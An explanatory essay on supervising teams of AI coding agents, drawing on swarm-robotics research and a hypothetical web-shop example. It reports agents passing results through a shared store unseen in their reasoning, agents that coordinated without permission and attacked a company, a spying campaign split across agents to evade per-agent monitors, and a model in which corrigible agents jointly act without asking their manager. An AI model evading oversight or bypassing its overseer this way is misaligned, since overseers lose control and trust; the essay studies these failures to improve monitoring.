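*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on how one person can supervise many robots, describes how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently and each needs its own commands, effort grows in proportion to their number. If they coordinate by themselves, the operator can treat the swarm as a single unit, and extra robots add little effort. If the operator has to manage the dependencies between them, as when several robots push one box, effort grows faster than the number of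 robots.

Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied military field exercises in mock towns, the last of which had more than 100 vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders chose a "play", as a quarterback does, and made small adjustments to it rather than steering individual vehicles. Their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

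These exercises are good evidence that one person can direct a large team, but weaker evidence that one person can check its work. A commander who selects a play doesn't need to know whether vehicle 63 did its part correctly, while the web shop's manager does need to know whether agent 6 got the tax right.

To supervise a swarm, the operator must also work out what the whole group is doing and predict what it will do next. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment on how much detail this takes. Operators guided a swarm searching for targets. At each step they received either the position of one robot, the swarm's centre and average direction, or the position of every robot. They did about as well with the centre and average direction as with every robot's position.

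That result depends on the robots doing much the same thing, so that their average position describes the whole flock. Thirty repairs have no similarly useful average. A display that reads "29 of 30 repairs pass their tests" looks reassuring even if the remaining repair multiplies every invoice by a hundred. A manager would find a short list of exceptions more useful, such as lines that agents have changed back and forth, tasks that many agents tried to claim, and files with several authors.

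Predicting a swarm is harder than describing it. In another experiment in the survey, people chose which of two behaviours would spread a swarm over more of an area with obstacles. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 60 to 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People can therefore learn how a swarm will react, but these operators still made mistakes by the end, even with only two simple behaviours to compare.

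### Choosing when to step in

It is sometimes better to wait before correcting a swarm, because it needs time to settle after each command, and a second command that arrives too soon can break a flock into pieces. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". In one target search that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators who issued frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust first. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that they do better when the display shows how near the robots are to agreement.

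Something similar could happen in the web shop. The manager decides at ten o'clock that prices should be in cents, then at twenty past decides on euros after all. By then, four agents have finished their changes, three are halfway and three have not read the first message. The program already mixes the two units when the second command arrives, and the agents may spend the next hour repairing each other's conversions. The manager should let the current changes merge, or pause everyone, before changing direction. Waiting makes sense only for redirecting work, so if an agent is deleting customer records, the manager should stop it at once.

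How overseers give commands also matters. In a foraging task, untrained operators did better when they chose a behaviour for the swarm directly than when they placed virtual beacons that triggered the same behaviours in nearby robots. Beacons work much like traces, so a manager who tries to steer agents by editing labels in the repository may have less success than one who can give an order to the whole team. However, the robots in this research followed simple rules, while a language model agent can understand a label that explains its purpose.

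### What a log of claims reveals

Most studies of coding agents examine pull requests, which record only the work that agents submitted. Sarkar cites a collection of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding products, in which agents produced changes faster than people did but had them accepted less often. Sarkar suggests that this is partly because of what happened before the pull request, when agents claimed tasks, collided and gave up. This is a conjecture, as nobody has yet compared records of that earlier activity with acceptance rates.

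Grite, the program that cut duplicate work to zero in Sarkar's experiment, logs these earlier steps. Each entry records the agent, the time, the task and the type of action. It also records whether the action overwrote another agent's value, whether it repeated finished work, and whether the agent got or failed to get a lease. Grite calculates each entry's identifier from its contents, so if anyone alters the entry later, the two no longer match.

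A program can then search the log for signs of trouble. One such sign is a series of refused claims, which Sarkar calls lock starvation. In the run that Sarkar designed to bring out failures, the program found 128 cases among agents that used only leases and 12 among agents that also had a record of finished work. Agents without leases had none because they had no lease requests to be refused. Pull requests contain no trace of refused claims or overwritten task records, and only a partial trace of repeated discovery of the same work. If two agents race to finish a task, the pull requests show only the winner. Sarkar has defined searches for such races and for abandoned claims but has not published counts of either.

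The log of refused claims would show the web shop's manager that the agents share the same preferences. When ten copies of one model all claim the same repair, nine are refused, and those nine then all claim the same next repair. If this continues, the log holds 45 refusals by the time each agent has a task. The pull requests would show only ten agents doing ten different repairs, as if the allocation had gone smoothly.

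Sarkar's agents were scripted, so the counts don't predict how often language models would fail in these ways. The log shows which agent acted, but its standard fields have no place for the reason behind a claim or for the principal whose request it serves. The manager could see that agents 3 and 8 kept overwriting each other but would have to look elsewhere to learn that one was working for sales and the other for accounts.

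### Agents that found a shared store

A log covers only the channels that someone thought to log. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, researchers at Tampere University in Finland tested what happens when agents share a channel without being told it is shared.

Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks, and two of them each had half of the same calculation. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The instructions offered each agent a store for intermediate results and described it as part of the agent's own workspace. They did not mention any other agents, but all four used the same store.

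Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first found the store empty. They saved their own halves, looked again, saw an entry with the name of the missing half, read it and submitted the right answer. The researchers built the experiment twice with separate code. Both partners answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store and the same instructions, they succeeded in no runs. Neither agent could work out the answer alone, so this result mainly confirms that they had no other route to it.

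Whether the agents read each other's entries depended mostly on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions. The agents still checked once at the start, but they had stopped checking by the time a partner saved anything. Someone writing that instruction for a real team would be unlikely to think of it as permission to cooperate.

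Some models rarely shared results but still used the ones they found. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 seldom saved their half to the store, so their partners usually found nothing there. When the researchers put the missing halves in the store beforehand, all four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5, used them in nearly every run. An overseer therefore can't rely on a model's habits to keep agents from using each other's results.

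Reading the agents' reasoning would not have revealed much either. In one version of the experiment, 381 agents with half of a calculation read an entry that another agent had written. Only 21 of them mentioned any other party in their recorded reasoning, and none of those running on GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6 Astra agents also saved their halves in every run, whether the store was shared or private, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. The information passed between agents without any sign that either meant to communicate.

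In the web shop, this could mislead a manager who asks two agents to calculate the quarter's tax independently. If both save subtotals in the same temporary folder, the second may pick up the first one's figure. The manager then counts the matching results as two confirmations, although there was only one calculation.

The researchers advise operators to treat any shared cache, folder or memory as a communication channel. If agents aren't meant to share information through it, operators should separate it by agent. If they are, operators should give entries distinct namespaces, so that two agents don't use the same name for different things, and log who wrote each entry. A program can then report every case in which one agent reads another's work.

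Without namespaces, reports of agents reading each other's entries include false alarms. In one set of 50 runs, GPT-5 Nano agents seemed to read each other's entries in 17. In 15 of those, they had only reopened their own entries, with names such as "calc", after another agent had overwritten them.

The experiment was small, and its task favoured discovery by naming the missing value, so its rates are weak evidence about ordinary projects. Unintended coordination also happens on a larger scale. Anderson recounts how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating coordinated without permission and attacked another company.

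### When each agent is easy to oversee but the team is not

Anderson argues that a group need not have the safety properties of its members. A team may be hard to monitor even if each agent is easy to monitor. Hackers have exploited this by dividing a spying campaign into harmless-looking parts and giving them to separate agents. A monitor that examines one agent at a time sees only that agent's part. The same can happen by accident. If one of the web shop's agents copies real customer addresses into a test file and another publishes the test files for outside programmers to use, together they leak the addresses through two actions that each look harmless alone.

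Gradient Institute describes a related difficulty in finding out who caused a failure. The record may be incomplete, or so long that nobody finds the decisive step. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because several reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. The oversized invoices are an example, since each agent's change was sensible by itself. The manager can't blame any one agent for them, but can still ask which check would have caught the mismatch.

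Anderson's other example is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically how a group can lack corrigibility even though each member has it. In the paper's example, agents A and B each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign without asking, scrap it, or wait for the marketing manager's decision. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40 per cent of the budget and B's gets 60 per cent.

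Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, though it is unsure of both figures. These are the results A expects:

| A's choice | B scraps | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

If B's campaign is ruled out, A prefers to wait for the manager, so by itself A is corrigible. If B launches, A prefers to launch too, because waiting would let the manager run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. B reasons the same way about A. If neither agent chooses at random, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking. Yet each expects a better result if both wait (0.39 for A and 0.40 for B) than if both launch (−0.10 and 0.10).

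The example is finely balanced, because A by itself prefers waiting by only 0.01. With these settings, an agent that expected its campaign to earn more than 0.5 would launch without asking even if it were alone. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two results. The failure depends on the manager making mistakes, since waiting would never be worse than launching if the manager always chose the best option. It also requires that agents can ignore the manager, and a repository that accepts no change without approval removes the option to launch.

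Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility does carry over to the group when the effects of the agents' actions simply add up. The date repair and the empty-basket repair meet this condition because each is worth the same whether or not the other happens, but the changes to the price function and the invoice page do not. The manager could therefore let agents handle unrelated repairs by themselves and decide on connected changes together. The proofs assume idealised agents that choose at the same moment and cannot talk, and nobody has shown that language model agents follow the same logic.

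### Fixed fields and private conversations

The best reply to these worries is that decentralized agents can coordinate through records that are easier to audit than a conversation. If every change has fixed fields for the agent, the task, the principal and the value it replaced, a program can list every line that agents working for different departments have changed back to an earlier value. A private conversation may contain the same facts, but they are harder to find among hundreds of messages. A program can also search the whole team's entries at once, which the case of the customer addresses requires.

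Gradient Institute recommends fixed fields for handing over work as well, covering the objective, sender, receiver and task. It warns that agents' communication may become harder to read as developers train them for efficiency, and that monitoring may give agents a reason to hide information in their messages. A field that accepts only "cents" or "euros" leaves little room for either problem, unlike a free-text note or a file name.

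This reply supports good records more than decentralization, because a planner could write its assignments in the same format. Fixed fields also capture only what their designer thought of. If the format had no field for currency, an overseer could read thirty complete entries without learning that two agents had assumed different currencies.

Gradient Institute suggests a test that could settle some of this. Reviewers receive the records of a finished job and reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures their accuracy and how long they take. The web shop could run this test on one week of work under a planner and one week under claims and traces.

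### How much one person can check

Even perfect records take time to read. If each of the shop's ten agents finishes a change every 20 minutes, the team produces 30 an hour. A manager who spends five minutes on each can check 12, or 40 per cent. With 100 agents, the share falls to 4 per cent, and a manager who picks changes at random would miss, on average, 24 out of 25 faulty ones.

People also get worse at checking as their workload increases. Gradient Institute describes how reviewers who face constant requests begin to trust the system too much, approve by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge the work. A sudden increase in team size may add to the problem. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people short clips of simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that disappeared. When a clip had eight more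 drones than the one before, people were less accurate than when the number had stayed the same. Only 18 people took part in this half of the study, and software could do the job of watching for a missing drone.

Gradient Institute mainly recommends sorting changes by risk. Suppose 10 of the large team's 300 hourly changes affect prices, payments or customer data. The manager can check all 10 in 50 minutes and leave the rest to automatic tests. But sorting can miss a risky change, since a new invoice page may look like a harmless layout change. Gradient Institute therefore also recommends planting known errors among the changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 with unlimited time but only 9 at their normal pace, the team is producing more than the reviewers can oversee. The organisation should then add reviewers or slow the agents down.

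A manager who spots an error must also be able to act on it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard shows confidence scores and reasons but gives operators no real way to verify or correct a decision. In the web shop, the person who sees the price function change for the fourth time needs the authority to freeze it.
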